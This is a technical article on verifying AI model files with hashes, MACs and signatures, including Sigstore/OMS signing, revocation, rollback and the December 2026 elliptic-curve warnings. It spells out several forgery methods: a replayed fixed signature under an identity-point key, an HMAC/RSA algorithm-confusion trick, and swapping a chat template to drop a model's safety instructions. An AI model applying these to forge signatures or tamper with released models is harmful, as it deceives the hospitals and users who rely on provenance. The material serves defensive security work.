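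Sigstore is optional in OMS. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) lists four options for publishers: a company's existing certificate authority, a self-signed certificate, a bare key pair, and a public or private Sigstore service. No authority vouches for a self-signed certificate, so the hospital has to get the certificate in advance, as it would a bare key.

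The specification's example command for Sigstore takes the expected identity and provider, while the one for certificates takes a root certificate but no publisher's name. The root certificate is enough if it belongs to the lab. If it belongs to a public certificate authority, the hospital must check the publisher's name separately, or a signature from another of the authority's customers might pass.

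Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) describes a central list that gives each type of signing key a default signature algorithm. The default for P-256 keys is ECDSA with SHA-256. Publishers who sign models through Sigstore with the OMS tool use this algorithm by default, because the tool relies on Sigstore's Python library, which generates P-256 keys. Organisations that run their own Sigstore service can restrict it to other algorithms, such as Ed25519.

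ECDSA's weakness to repeated nonces matters less here than it did for Sony. Each one-time key makes only a couple of signatures, and an attacker who recovered the key from those signatures would have to use it before the certificate expired.

According to NVIDIA's account in the CoSAI paper, every model it has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has had an OMS signature. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a different approach prototyped at Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, where the hub signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Publishers don't have to do anything extra, which probably matters a great deal for adoption.

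Because the hub acts as the login provider, an attacker who took over its login system could issue a token for any account and sign an altered model in that account's name. CoSAI's statement that signing eliminates the risk from a malicious distributor therefore doesn't apply to this design. The signature still protects against a dishonest mirror, or an intruder who can write to the hub's storage but can't issue tokens. It can't reveal changes that somebody made between training and upload.

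OpenSSF calls the Kaggle work both an integration and an experiment, so it is unclear how many of Kaggle's models are signed. Nobody seems to have published a count for Kaggle, Hugging Face or public models in general. CoSAI called NGC the first major hub to provide verifiable models at scale, which suggests that signatures were rare elsewhere in 2025.

Even a count of signatures would not show how many users check them, and in ordinary software few do so by default. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 programs that download and install software packages, using a simulated repository that had added malicious code to its packages. Only the program for the Go language verified signatures without extra configuration. Six others could do so if the user set them up. Nine had missing or incomplete verification, including pip and uv, which install most Python machine-learning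 software. The remaining nine had no signatures to check.

### One signature for every message

On 3 December 2026, the security company Chainguard disclosed a flaw in Sigstore that its AI-driven testing system had found. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker with one stolen login token could have kept signing files in the victim's name indefinitely. The attack combined a degenerate key with the way Sigstore uses timestamps.

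Sigstore accepted the identity point of the Ed25519 curve as a public key. As with the dishonest publisher's key, the term containing the message drops out of the verification equation, leaving [S]B = R. A RustSec advisory about the same mistake in another library, dcrypt-sign, gives one solution to this equation, S = 1 and R = B, which is a 64-byte signature valid for every message.

The certificate's ten-minute life should have limited the damage. But the timestamp covers the signature, not the manifest. This is normally enough for Sigstore, because a new manifest needs a new signature and the new signature needs a new timestamp. With the neutral point as the key, the signature never changes, so one timestamp is enough for any number of manifests. An attack on the lab could have gone like this:

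1. At 10:00 on 1 March, the attacker steals a login token for the lab's release account and asks Fulcio for a certificate with the neutral point as the public key. The attacker uses the fixed signature to "prove" possession of the private key, and gets a certificate that lasts until 10:10.
2. At 10:02, the attacker gets a timestamp for the fixed signature.
3. In June, the attacker writes a manifest for a harmful model and attaches the certificate, signature and timestamp from March.
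4. The hospital's software finds the lab's identity in a genuine certificate, a valid signature on the manifest, and a timestamp from within the ten minutes. It accepts the model.

The attacker needs no secret in June, so anyone else with a copy of the March files could do the same. A log entry is harder to reuse because it contains the digest of the manifest. If the hospital had required a matching log entry, the attacker would have had to add a new entry to the public log for each forgery.

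In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, Buchanan (2026) exploited a comparable gap in C2PA, a standard for recording where photographs come from. C2PA lets the signer leave parts of a file out of the signature. Buchanan used this to produce a picture of winning lottery numbers with a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. In both cases the timestamping service worked correctly, but its timestamp did not cover the data the attacker changed.

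Chainguard reported the Sigstore flaw on 22 November, and the maintainers released coordinated fixes for the Go, Rust and Python software that day. Rejecting neutral-point keys at Fulcio would prevent new certificates for them, but verifiers also need to reject those keys in case somebody obtained a certificate earlier. A hospital that checks models with the OMS tool therefore needs the corrected Python library. RustSec advises users of dcrypt-sign to audit their stored keys and review past decisions that relied on keys from outside.

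### Stolen keys, stolen logins and revocation

Someone who steals a long-lived key can sign new models until verifiers stop accepting the key. CoSAI gives this as a reason to use short-lived certificates, and cites the SolarWinds attack as an example of a leaked key. That is a poor example, because the intruders inserted their code while SolarWinds was building its software and the company then signed the result itself, which a ten-minute certificate would not have prevented.

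When a key is stolen, the authority usually revokes its certificate by announcing that verifiers should no longer accept it. Revocation works only for verifiers that receive the announcement. In the eMudhra case, Chrome blocked the eight certificates on the evening of the report and Firefox did so a few hours later. But Helme notes that most software other than browsers doesn't check for revocation by default. His examples include curl, Python and git, which are the kinds of tools people use to download models.

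Such software needs its own update. Checkmarx's *Eight Compromised Certificate Authority Keys Have Put The Internet At Risk* (2026) reports that the Go team released one on 20 October with a built-in list of the eight keys to reject. A hospital that didn't install it, or an equivalent for its own tools, could have kept trusting keys that anyone could guess.

Sigstore avoids most of this because its certificates expire before anyone could revoke them. Attackers have to target the login instead. A token may be valid for only a few minutes, but someone who controls the account or the release pipeline can request another. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), attackers of LiteLLM, software for calling language models, used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens. They then published a malicious release that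 stole credentials and installed a backdoor. If the project's pipeline had signed its releases automatically, the malicious release could have had a valid signature.

In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed guidance on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*).

Someone else can also acquire a publisher's identity without stealing it. The npm registry for JavaScript packages lets a project publish through its GitHub login instead of a stored password. Zorz (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* that when projects abandoned their GitHub repository names, anyone who claimed one of those names could publish new versions of the matching packages. This exposed more than 1,500 packages. GitHub now cancels a link between a package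 and a repository if nobody validates it within 48 hours, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026).

The same could happen with a model if the lab renamed its GitHub account and a stranger took the old name. The stranger could then get genuine Fulcio certificates for the identity that the hospital still expects. Fulcio's certificates for GitHub workflows also contain a permanent repository number, which does not pass to the new owner of a name. The hospital could check that number as well, but the OMS example command checks only the identity and the provider.

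If someone steals a lab's login, the lab can recover its account, but any signature the thief made in the meantime remains valid because the certificate was genuine and the timestamp is correct. The lab has to tell its users which digests to reject, and it can do that only if it knows what the thief signed.

### Who watches the log

A transparency log can supply that list, since Rekor records the identity and digest for every signature that goes through it. A rogue insider can still sign a model in the company's name, and the hospital's check will still pass because the log entry is genuine. Sigstore's claim that monitoring the log prevents such releases is therefore overstated.

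Suppose the insider signs a harmful model on Friday evening and the hospital downloads it on Saturday. The lab could run a program that compares every new log entry under its identities with its list of approved releases. The program might raise an alarm within minutes, early enough to warn the hospital. Without such a program, the entry could remain in the log unnoticed for years. The hospital cannot do the comparison itself unless the lab publishes the list.

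Searching the log for the lab's own identities would also miss an impostor with a similar name. A thief can avoid leaving an entry if the hospital accepts signatures that have only a timestamp, or signatures made with a long-lived key and not logged.

In the eMudhra case, nobody had found website certificates from the eight weak authorities in public logs. Chrome accepts only website certificates that appear in these logs, so the Chrome team could conclude that no forged certificate had worked in the browser by default. Helme agrees, but adds that logs detect wrongly issued certificates without preventing them, and that much software doesn't check logs. The logs also record only website certificates, so they give no such reassurance about the two code-signing keys.

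A public log exposes to anyone which of the lab's accounts sign and when, including an engineer's email address. OMS allows a private Sigstore service, which keeps these details inside the organisation. But then outsiders cannot watch for forgeries, and the insider who signed the harmful model may work for the people who run the log.

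## The three mechanisms compared

The hospital can check its copy of the model with a pinned digest, a MAC tag or the lab's signature. Its software has to read all 141 GB of weights for any of these checks, and reading them takes up nearly all of the checking time, so speed is rarely a reason to prefer one method. The table assumes SHA-256, HMAC-SHA-256 and Ed25519 unless it names another algorithm.

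| | Secure hash | MAC | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can create a valid value | Anyone | Anyone with the shared key, including the verifier | Only the holder of the private key |
| Who can check it | Anyone with the reference digest | Only holders of the shared key | Anyone with the public key |
| Whom it can convince | Anyone who trusts the source of the reference digest | The other holder of the key, but no outsider | Anyone who accepts that the public key is the lab's |
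| What must stay secret | Nothing | The shared key, at both ends | The private key, at the lab |
| What needs a safe channel | A new digest for every release | The key, once, over a channel that also keeps it secret | The public key, root certificate or login identity, once |
| Size | 32 bytes | 32 bytes for each separate key | 64 bytes, or 3,309 with ML-DSA-65 |
| Time to check the model | About 7 minutes of hashing | The same, plus about 10 microseconds | The same, plus about 0.1 milliseconds |
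| Stops accidental damage? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stops a network or mirror attacker? | Yes, if the digest came another way | Yes | Yes, if the public key came another way |
| Stops an attacker who controls the hub? | Only if the digest came from elsewhere | Yes, if the key is not on the hub | Only if the public key came from elsewhere |
| Stops an insider who can read the verifier's keys? | Yes, as there is no key to read | No | Yes |
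| Stops a dishonest publisher? | No | No | No, but it leaves evidence of who signed |

The insider in the table can read the hospital's keys but cannot change the pinned digest or stored public key that its software uses for verification. Someone who can replace either with their own can defeat the hash or signature check that depends on it.

Tag and signature size starts to matter when a project authenticates many small items separately. For 10 million training examples, HMAC tags would take up 320 MB, Ed25519 signatures 640 MB, and ML-DSA-65 signatures 33 GB. The project can avoid this by building a Merkle tree over the examples and signing only the root. Checking one example then requires the root signature and a 768-byte proof made up of 24 digests.

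### Rolling back to an older version

An attacker who controls the hub can keep serving January's version 1 after the lab releases the corrected version 2 in March, because the old signature or MAC tag is still valid. A pinned digest is slightly better, since a hospital that has already switched its pin to version 2 will reject version 1.

The usual remedy starts with a version number in the signed manifest. The hospital's software stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything lower. This protects a hospital that has already installed version 2, but not one that has never seen it. It also fails if the hospital restores its server from a January backup, because the stored number goes back to 1. A thief with the lab's key could also sign a release with the largest number the software can store. The hospital would then reject every genuine release until the lab, using a key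 the thief didn't have, got it to reset the number.

The lab can limit how long the hub can withhold a new version by signing a short statement every few days. The statement gives the current version number, the digest of that version's manifest, and an expiry date seven days ahead. The hospital accepts a model only with an unexpired statement. If the lab signs a statement for version 1 on 2 March and releases version 2 on 3 March, the attacker can keep the hospital on version 1 until 9 March at the latest. The hospital's clock has to be right, since an attacker who can set it back can reuse an old statement.

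A shorter period narrows that gap but makes failures more likely. If the lab's signing system is down for longer than the period, every hospital's check fails at once. A hospital whose wards use the model every day might prefer that a failed check raise an alarm rather than block the model.

Frequent signing also means keeping a key on a networked machine. The lab can limit the danger by using two keys. One stays offline and signs manifests, and the other signs only statements of which manifest is current. An attacker who controls the hub and steals the online key can hide new releases for as long as the key is trusted, and can pass off an old release as current to a hospital that has never installed a newer one. But the attacker cannot introduce a new model, and a hospital that has version 2 will reject version 1 because of its lower number. The Update Framework, a widely used design for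 distributing software updates, divides its keys in a similar way.

A hospital that can contact the lab directly can check that its manifest is current without using a clock. It sends a random 128-bit number, and the lab replies with the digest of the current manifest and a MAC tag over the number and the digest. The attacker cannot reuse an old reply because the number is new each time. A MAC is enough here because only the hospital needs to verify the reply.

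### Two models under one name

An auditor tests a model called version 2 and publishes a favourable report. The lab then sends the hospital a cheaper model that makes more mistakes and also calls it version 2. Every check passes without a hash collision, because the lab signs both manifests or gives each customer the digest or tag for that customer's own files.

The three mechanisms provide different evidence if the hospital and the auditor compare their copies. With digests alone, they learn that their files differ but cannot show who is responsible. With MACs, the lab can claim that the hospital altered its copy and computed a new tag, which the hospital could have done. With signatures, the two manifests have the same name and version, different digests, and valid signatures under the same key. Anyone can check this, so the lab would have to explain why it signed both.

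But customers rarely compare digests. If the lab sends a different model to one of its 1,000 customers, and 20 customers picked at random compare digests, there is only a 2% chance that the targeted customer is among them.

The remedy is for the lab to publish one list with the name, version and manifest digest of every release, so that each customer can compare its own digest with the list. An auditor's report can serve the same purpose if it includes the digest of the model the auditor tested. The list should be append-only, like a transparency log, so that the lab cannot change an entry for one customer and then change it back. The list's operator could still show different copies to different customers, who can detect this only by comparing the copies they received.

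The hospital must also check that the list has only one entry for version 2. Otherwise the lab could add both manifests, and each customer would find the one it was given. Labs often have good reasons to ship different files, such as a quantised copy for smaller machines, but each file needs its own name. The digest does not reveal the weights, so a lab can publish it even for a model it sells privately, though competitors will see when each version came out.

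### What each mechanism rests on

A pinned digest depends on the hash function and on the channel that delivered the digest. HMAC needs less from the hash function, because Bellare's proof does not require collision resistance, but it needs a key that stays secret in two places. Most signatures need collision resistance, a secret private key, a reliable link between the public key and the lab, and a mathematical problem that nobody can solve. A practical way to produce SHA-256 collisions would weaken most signatures but probably not HMAC. A solution to the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem would weaken only signatures.

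NIST defines the security levels of its post-quantum schemes by comparison with hash functions and ciphers. Cloudflare's *The state of the post-quantum Internet* lists five levels. Breaking a level 1 scheme must be at least as hard as finding an AES-128 key by brute force. Breaking a level 2 scheme, such as ML-DSA-44, must be at least as hard as finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force. Levels 3, 4 and 5 use AES-192, SHA-384 and AES-256. This choice of benchmarks suggests that NIST doesn't expect hash functions and ciphers to fail before the newer schemes.

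### Quantum search against hashes and MACs

A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm, published in 1996, can find one right answer among N unsorted candidates in about 0.79 × √N steps, whereas an ordinary search takes N/2 on average. This reduces the work of finding a 128-bit HMAC key from about 2^127 trials to about 2^64.

The reduction gives an attacker limited help because the steps have to run one after another. A quantum computer testing a million HMAC keys a second, an optimistic speed, would need about 460,000 years. A million of them running Grover's algorithm would be only √1,000,000, or 1,000, times faster and would still need about 460 years, whereas an ordinary search runs a million times faster on a million machines. With a 256-bit key, the search takes about 2^128 steps, which is out of reach. Quantum computers don't make guessing tags any easier, since the attacker has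 to submit each guess to the verifier.

For SHA-256, Grover's algorithm finds a preimage in about 2^128 steps. Another quantum algorithm finds collisions in about 2^85 steps, compared with 2^128 for the non-quantum method. But it has to store about 2^85 digests, which take up more than 10^27 bytes, in memory that the quantum computer can search directly. A team that is still worried can use SHA-512 and 256-bit MAC keys, which add almost no overhead.

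### Why RSA and elliptic curves fall to a quantum computer

Shor's algorithm, from 1994, does far more damage to signatures because it uses a pattern in the mathematics behind them. In RSA, the pattern is that the powers of a number repeat when taken modulo n. With the toy modulus n = 33, the powers of 5 are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, after which they repeat, so the period is 10. Halfway through the period, 5⁵ is 23. Subtracting 1 gives 22, and the largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, which is one of the secret primes.

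Some starting numbers do not work, but a few tries are usually enough. Finding the period is the hard part. No publicly known method lets an ordinary computer do it in a reasonable time for a 2,048-bit modulus. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers for a huge range of exponents in a single combined state, then apply the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the period measurable.

Elliptic curves have a similar pattern. An ECDSA public key is Q = [w]G, where w is the private key. For any whole numbers a and b, the point [a]G + [b]Q stays the same when a rises by w and b falls by 1, because adding [w]G and subtracting Q cancel out. The results therefore repeat with a step of (w, −1), and a quantum computer that finds this step has found the private key.

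Longer signature keys add little protection against a quantum attack, because the attacker's work grows only with roughly the cube of the key length. Moving from the curve P-256 to P-384 makes the attack about 3.4 times as much work. Nobody knows of a comparable pattern to exploit in SHA-256 or HMAC, so an attacker has to use general search against them. Cloudflare describes today's quantum computers as too weak to break any key in use.

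### Official plans and the lattice results

Until December 2026, governments were planning mainly for that future machine. On 27 October, NIST (2026) announced the final version of IR 8547, its plan for replacing the vulnerable schemes. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) lists the old standards and the schemes that should replace them. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size after 2030. NIST normally calls an algorithm "deprecated" when people may still use it if they accept some risk.

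The plan supports an executive order from June. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the order requires the US government's most important systems to adopt post-quantum signatures by 2031 and gives agencies until 2035 to finish the whole migration.

On 30 November, Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical basis of ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for agreeing on encryption keys. The most prominent result is a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that makes schemes more efficient. Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) came out on the same day as the results.

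For a fixed number of lattice components, the algorithm takes about n^(c·log n) steps, where n is the size of each component and c is an unspecified factor. For very large n, this grows far more slowly than the number of steps in earlier attacks. For ML-DSA, n is only 256, so the number of steps depends heavily on c. With logarithms to base 2, log n is 8 and the formula gives 2^(64c), which is 2^64 if c is 1 and 2^1024 if c is 16. CIRG estimated that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break ML-DSA-44, the smallest version. Earlier attacks need far fewer operations than that but are still far from practical.

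Anthropic reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme. CIRG nevertheless expects others to improve the quantum attack soon. It also mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. It recommends going ahead with the move to post-quantum schemes, choosing the highest security level an application can support, and combining schemes that rest on different mathematics.

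Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises organisations that already use ML-DSA to do nothing for now, because rushing to change keys could introduce a mistake. This is consistent with recommending a higher level of ML-DSA to a lab that has yet to choose one. Signing with ML-DSA-87 instead of ML-DSA-44 adds only 2,207 bytes to each signature. Higher levels also use more lattice components, and the computation needed for the new attack rises steeply with their number.

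### The December warnings

Two days later, on 2 December, NSA (2026) told the owners, operators and vendors of National Security Systems, which include classified and military networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum schemes. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but it did not name the systems. In a joint statement the same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat".

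A technical advisory released with the NSA's announcement tells operators to look for algorithms outside its approved lists. Its examples include elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, such as P-256, and EdDSA, the family that includes Ed25519. For root certificates, the advisory sets 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as the minimum when updating infrastructure, though a footnote allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems. Matishak and Martin point out that the advisory does not describe any of the flagged algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for national security systems anyway.

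On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their plans and promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms, only five weeks after publishing IR 8547. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that NIST's confidence seems to refer to the published lattice work, and that NIST did not address the undisclosed findings.

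The same day, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that, from 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject a website's certificate if any certificate authority above it in the chain uses a P-256 key. The only reason Google gave was "increased urgency". The rule does not apply to the website's own key or to private authorities that an organisation has added to the browser. According to Hurst's *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (2026), about a quarter of unexpired web certificates depend on an authority with a P-256 key, but nearly all of these certificates will expire before the rule takes effect.

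Mozilla, which makes Firefox, also announced a move away from P-256 but set no date. *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes Mozilla's cryptographers as saying that nobody had told them what the discoveries were. They assumed that attacks by ordinary computers on at least one widely used public-key system had advanced substantially. They thought this could mean an immediate but narrow threat to valuable targets from well-equipped states.

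In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed, but they do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. Both now intend to move their own systems to post-quantum schemes in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

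Outsiders may have to wait to learn more. Soghoian cites a 6 December Reuters report that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including that the agency see the findings first.

### What outsiders infer about 256-bit curves

No official statement describes P-256 or Ed25519 as weak. People drew that conclusion from the NSA's advisory and the browser makers' actions.

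Within hours of the NSA's advisory, Valsorda (2026) concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Valsorda, who maintains the Go language's cryptography libraries, noticed that the advisory's examples include P-256 and EdDSA but not RSA. The examples also include pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses groups of about the same size. Valsorda expects the attack to run on ordinary computers, because a quantum algorithm would pose little threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the NSA mentioned none.

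Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance had already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits. The list might therefore have looked the same without any new attack. Two days later, after Chrome's announcement, Hurst wrote that the new rule supported Valsorda's view. Google runs the certificate authority with the most certificates to replace, and Chrome imposed that work during a month when many operations teams avoid changes.

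Garrett (2026) compared the key sizes in *What do we do with keys?*. NIST rates P-256 and 3,072-bit RSA as equally strong, at 128 bits, and 2,048-bit RSA as weaker. Yet the advisory allows 2,048-bit RSA in some cases but not P-256. The NSA may know of old equipment that needs 2,048-bit RSA, but of none that supports P-256 and not P-384. Or P-256 may now be weaker than 2,048-bit RSA. Chrome's rule favours the second explanation, because Chrome still accepts certificate authorities with 2,048-bit RSA keys.

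Garrett, a security developer and not a cryptographer, also looked for a lower limit on the strength of P-256. Chrome accepts P-256 keys for individual websites but rejects 1,024-bit RSA keys, which might mean that P-256 is still stronger. This is weak evidence, because a stolen website key lets an attacker impersonate only that site, and Chrome's developers may have dealt with the more dangerous keys first.

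Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, drew the same inference from the advisory and later added that a reliable source had confirmed a break of P-256. Schneier did not know the details, and stressed that cryptographers call an algorithm broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can attack it in practice. Others who may know more disagree about how alarmed to be. Soghoian reports that the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume both RSA and elliptic curves were affected, while Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought that was reading too much into the advisories.

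A new attack by ordinary computers would explain why the NSA and Google still accept P-384. The best publicly known general attack on a curve takes roughly as many steps as the square root of its number of points, which is 2^128 for P-256 and 2^192 for P-384. If, for illustration, a new method needed only the cube root, breaking P-256 would take about 2^85 steps, which a rich state might eventually manage, while P-384 would still take 2^128. The larger curve would make little difference against a quantum computer, and Hurst recalls that Google's certificate authority chose the faster P-256 for this reason.

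A weakness in P-256 is therefore likely, but its severity is unknown. There is less evidence against Ed25519. The NSA listed Ed25519, but it usually approves one algorithm of each kind and had never approved this one, and Chrome's rule does not mention it. Ed25519 should be about as weak as P-256 if the new attack works on elliptic curves in general, but it could be unaffected if the attack depends on some special feature of P-256.

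### Choosing a mechanism

A pinned digest suits a file that will not change and a verifier who can receive the 32-byte digest safely, such as a hospital that wants exactly the model an auditor tested. There is no key to steal, and nothing announced in December 2026 affects it.

HMAC is the better choice for data that returns to the organisation that wrote it, such as cached datasets and checkpoints. It also works between a lab and one hospital that trust each other, though the hospital would have no proof in a later dispute. The weaknesses in public-key cryptography don't affect an HMAC tag, but they could expose the HMAC key if the two sides agreed on it over a connection that used a weak curve.

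A lab must sign the models it releases to strangers, or to customers who may later need to convince a court. It should include a version number in the signed manifest and publish the manifest's digest in a public list. ML-DSA is the obvious choice for new releases among the signature schemes NIST has standardised. If the lab's tools cannot produce ML-DSA signatures yet, it can use P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap, according to the NSA's advisory.

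Labs that already sign with P-256 through Sigstore have some protection, because an attacker who needs a week to compute a one-time key will get it after its ten-minute certificate has expired. But this protection depends on the keys of the certificate authority, the log and the timestamping service. Those keys last for years, and an attacker who computed the right ones could issue certificates or backdate signatures. They are the keys to replace first, just as Chrome began with the certificate authorities.

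Hardware complicates the choice because, as Garrett notes, most security chips more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Extracting a key from such a chip costs perhaps tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key in the chip may still be safer than a stronger key on an ordinary disk, where any intruder could copy it. Only the small group that knows the attack can compare the two costs.

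### Making algorithms replaceable

The NSA wants new equipment to have enough processing power and memory for future algorithms, and CIRG wants systems in which one scheme can quickly replace another. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) treats the ability to switch algorithms as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. For model signing, switching requires signatures labelled with their algorithm, verifiers that can learn new algorithms through an update, and a rule for when to stop accepting old ones.

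A verifier must not use a message's algorithm label to decide how to check its signature. Some web software used to read the algorithm's name from the message and pass the stored key to the matching function. An attacker could compute an HMAC tag using the bytes of the publisher's RSA public key as the HMAC key, then label the message "HMAC". The software would run HMAC with the same bytes and accept the message. A verifier can prevent this by storing the permitted algorithm with each key and rejecting any other.

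During a change of algorithm, the lab can sign each manifest twice, for example with Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65, which takes 3,373 bytes for the two signatures. A forger then has to break both schemes if the hospital requires both signatures. If the hospital accepts either one, breaking the weaker scheme is enough, so the combination is less secure than ML-DSA alone. Verifiers that support only Ed25519 will keep accepting forgeries until someone updates them. Valsorda likewise argues that authentication is safe only once a verifier no longer accepts any vulnerable trust anchor.

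### Signatures that must stay valid for years

A court case about the hospital's model might begin in 2036. If anyone can compute the lab's 2026 private key by then, a signature under that key proves little, because a forger could have made it recently. The lab could deny its own genuine signature, and the hospital could not refute the denial unless it could show that the signature existed before anyone could compute the key.

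A timestamp can show that if it was issued before the signature scheme weakened and the timestamping service used a scheme that is still secure. Before the service's scheme weakens too, the hospital has to get a new timestamp covering the signature and the earlier timestamp. If the hash function is also in doubt, the new timestamp should cover a fresh digest of the whole model, because an old digest might match a second file.

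The secrecy around the December findings makes it hard to say how early a timestamp must be to count as "in time". A timestamp from January 2027 would show that a P-256 signature existed by then, but someone who had found the same weakness years earlier could already have forged it. This is far-fetched in an ordinary commercial dispute, but a lab whose enemies include intelligence agencies might take it seriously.

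Digests give more durable evidence than signatures do. If the lab prints the 32-byte digest of a manifest in a newspaper in December 2026, anyone can confirm in 2036 that the manifest is at least that old, even if elliptic-curve and lattice-based signatures have been broken by then. One digest can cover thousands of releases if the lab publishes the root of a Merkle tree. The printed digest doesn't prove that the lab approved each release, so the lab still needs a signature for that.

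SLH-DSA is the most cautious choice for such a signature, since its security depends only on hash functions. Its slow signing hardly matters to a lab that publishes a few models a month. The lab can add an ML-DSA signature for verifiers that don't support SLH-DSA.

If equipment cannot change its public key, the buyer has to decide before purchase which signature algorithm it will use. The NSA singles out firmware signatures and the keys built into hardware, because replacing them later may mean replacing the device. A scanner that the hospital buys in December 2026 and uses for 15 years will still be checking signed models in 2041, six years after the last federal deadline. If the only key in its permanent memory is a P-256 key, no later update can fix that, however the update is signed.

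## What a signature on a model covers

A hospital checks a lab's signature because it wants to know whether the model will handle patient records as well as it did in the lab's tests. The signature alone can't show that. To get from "the signature is valid" to "the model behaves as its publisher tested it", the hospital needs five further premises:

1. The public key belongs to the lab.
2. The lab meant to sign these bytes, and they are the ones it tested.
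3. The signature covers every file that affects the model's behaviour.
4. Nobody has converted the model since the lab signed it.
5. Nobody tampered with the training in a way that the lab's tests missed.

Certificates and pinned keys support the premise about the key, but no signature can show that the training data was clean. The other three premises depend on which files the lab signs and which files the hospital runs. Even if all five premises hold, the lab's test results apply only if the hospital runs the model with similar software and settings on similar records.

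A lab can sign the wrong bytes by mistake. A signing tool lists every file it finds in the release folder in a manifest, including a chat template left over from a debugging session. The folder might also contain a symbolic link (a pointer to a file stored elsewhere), and the tool could then hash a file that nobody meant to release. According to Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the OMS tool stops with an error when it finds a symbolic link, unless the user has allowed them. The leftover template is harder to catch unless the lab compares the manifest with digests of the files it tested.

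### An OMS manifest for the hospital's model

Suppose the release folder contains 36 files: the 30 weight files, their index, two configuration files and three tokeniser files, one of which includes the chat template. With the OMS tool, signing goes as follows:

1. **List the files.** The tool records each file's path within the folder and skips the files on its ignore list.
2. **Hash each file.** It computes a SHA-256 digest of each whole file, which gives 36 pairs of a path and a digest.
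3. **Write the manifest.** It puts the pairs in a fixed order, such as alphabetical order by path, and places them in an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files.
4. **Sign.** It signs the statement, then puts the statement and the signature in one envelope.
5. **Bundle.** It adds what a verifier will need, such as a certificate and a log entry, and saves everything as one small file, model.sig.

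To verify the model, the hospital's software first checks the signature on the manifest inside model.sig. It then hashes the hospital's copy of the files to make a second manifest and compares the two, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. The signer and the hospital have to hash the files the same way. The tool can also split files into 1 GB pieces and hash them in parallel. That would give about 150 entries for the weights instead of 30, and they would not match a manifest of whole files.

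Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on a 2-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family. Deleting one configuration file after signing makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact.

A lab could instead sign each file separately, but Red Hat points out that people could then mix and match signed files. Suppose version 2 of the hospital's model has new weights and a new chat template with instructions for reporting drug doses. An attacker could combine the new weights with the template from version 1. Every file would have a valid signature from the lab, but the lab would never have tested them together. One signature over the whole manifest prevents this.

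### File names, order and ignored files

The manifest must include file names because the loading software uses them to decide what each file is for. Suppose the folder also held a second chat template, for internal testing, that leaves out the lab's safety instructions. If the manifest listed only digests, an attacker could swap the names of the two templates and every digest would still be on the list.

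The verifier also has to detect extra files. An attacker could leave all 36 files unchanged and add a 37th, such as a separate template file that the loading software uses instead of the template in the tokeniser's configuration. A verifier that checked only the 36 listed files would miss it. The OMS tool compares two whole manifests, so an extra file makes them differ. IBM, which offers signatures on its Granite models as an experimental feature, tells users to make sure, before they run the check, that they have not added, removed or modified any files.

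The order of the pairs matters when people identify a manifest by its digest. Rebuilding the manifest with the same 36 pairs in a different order would change its bytes and therefore its digest, so the hospital would reject it if it had pinned the original digest. Order matters less in an ordinary OMS check because model.sig contains the signed statement. The hospital can check the signature on the exact bytes the lab signed and then compare the pairs.

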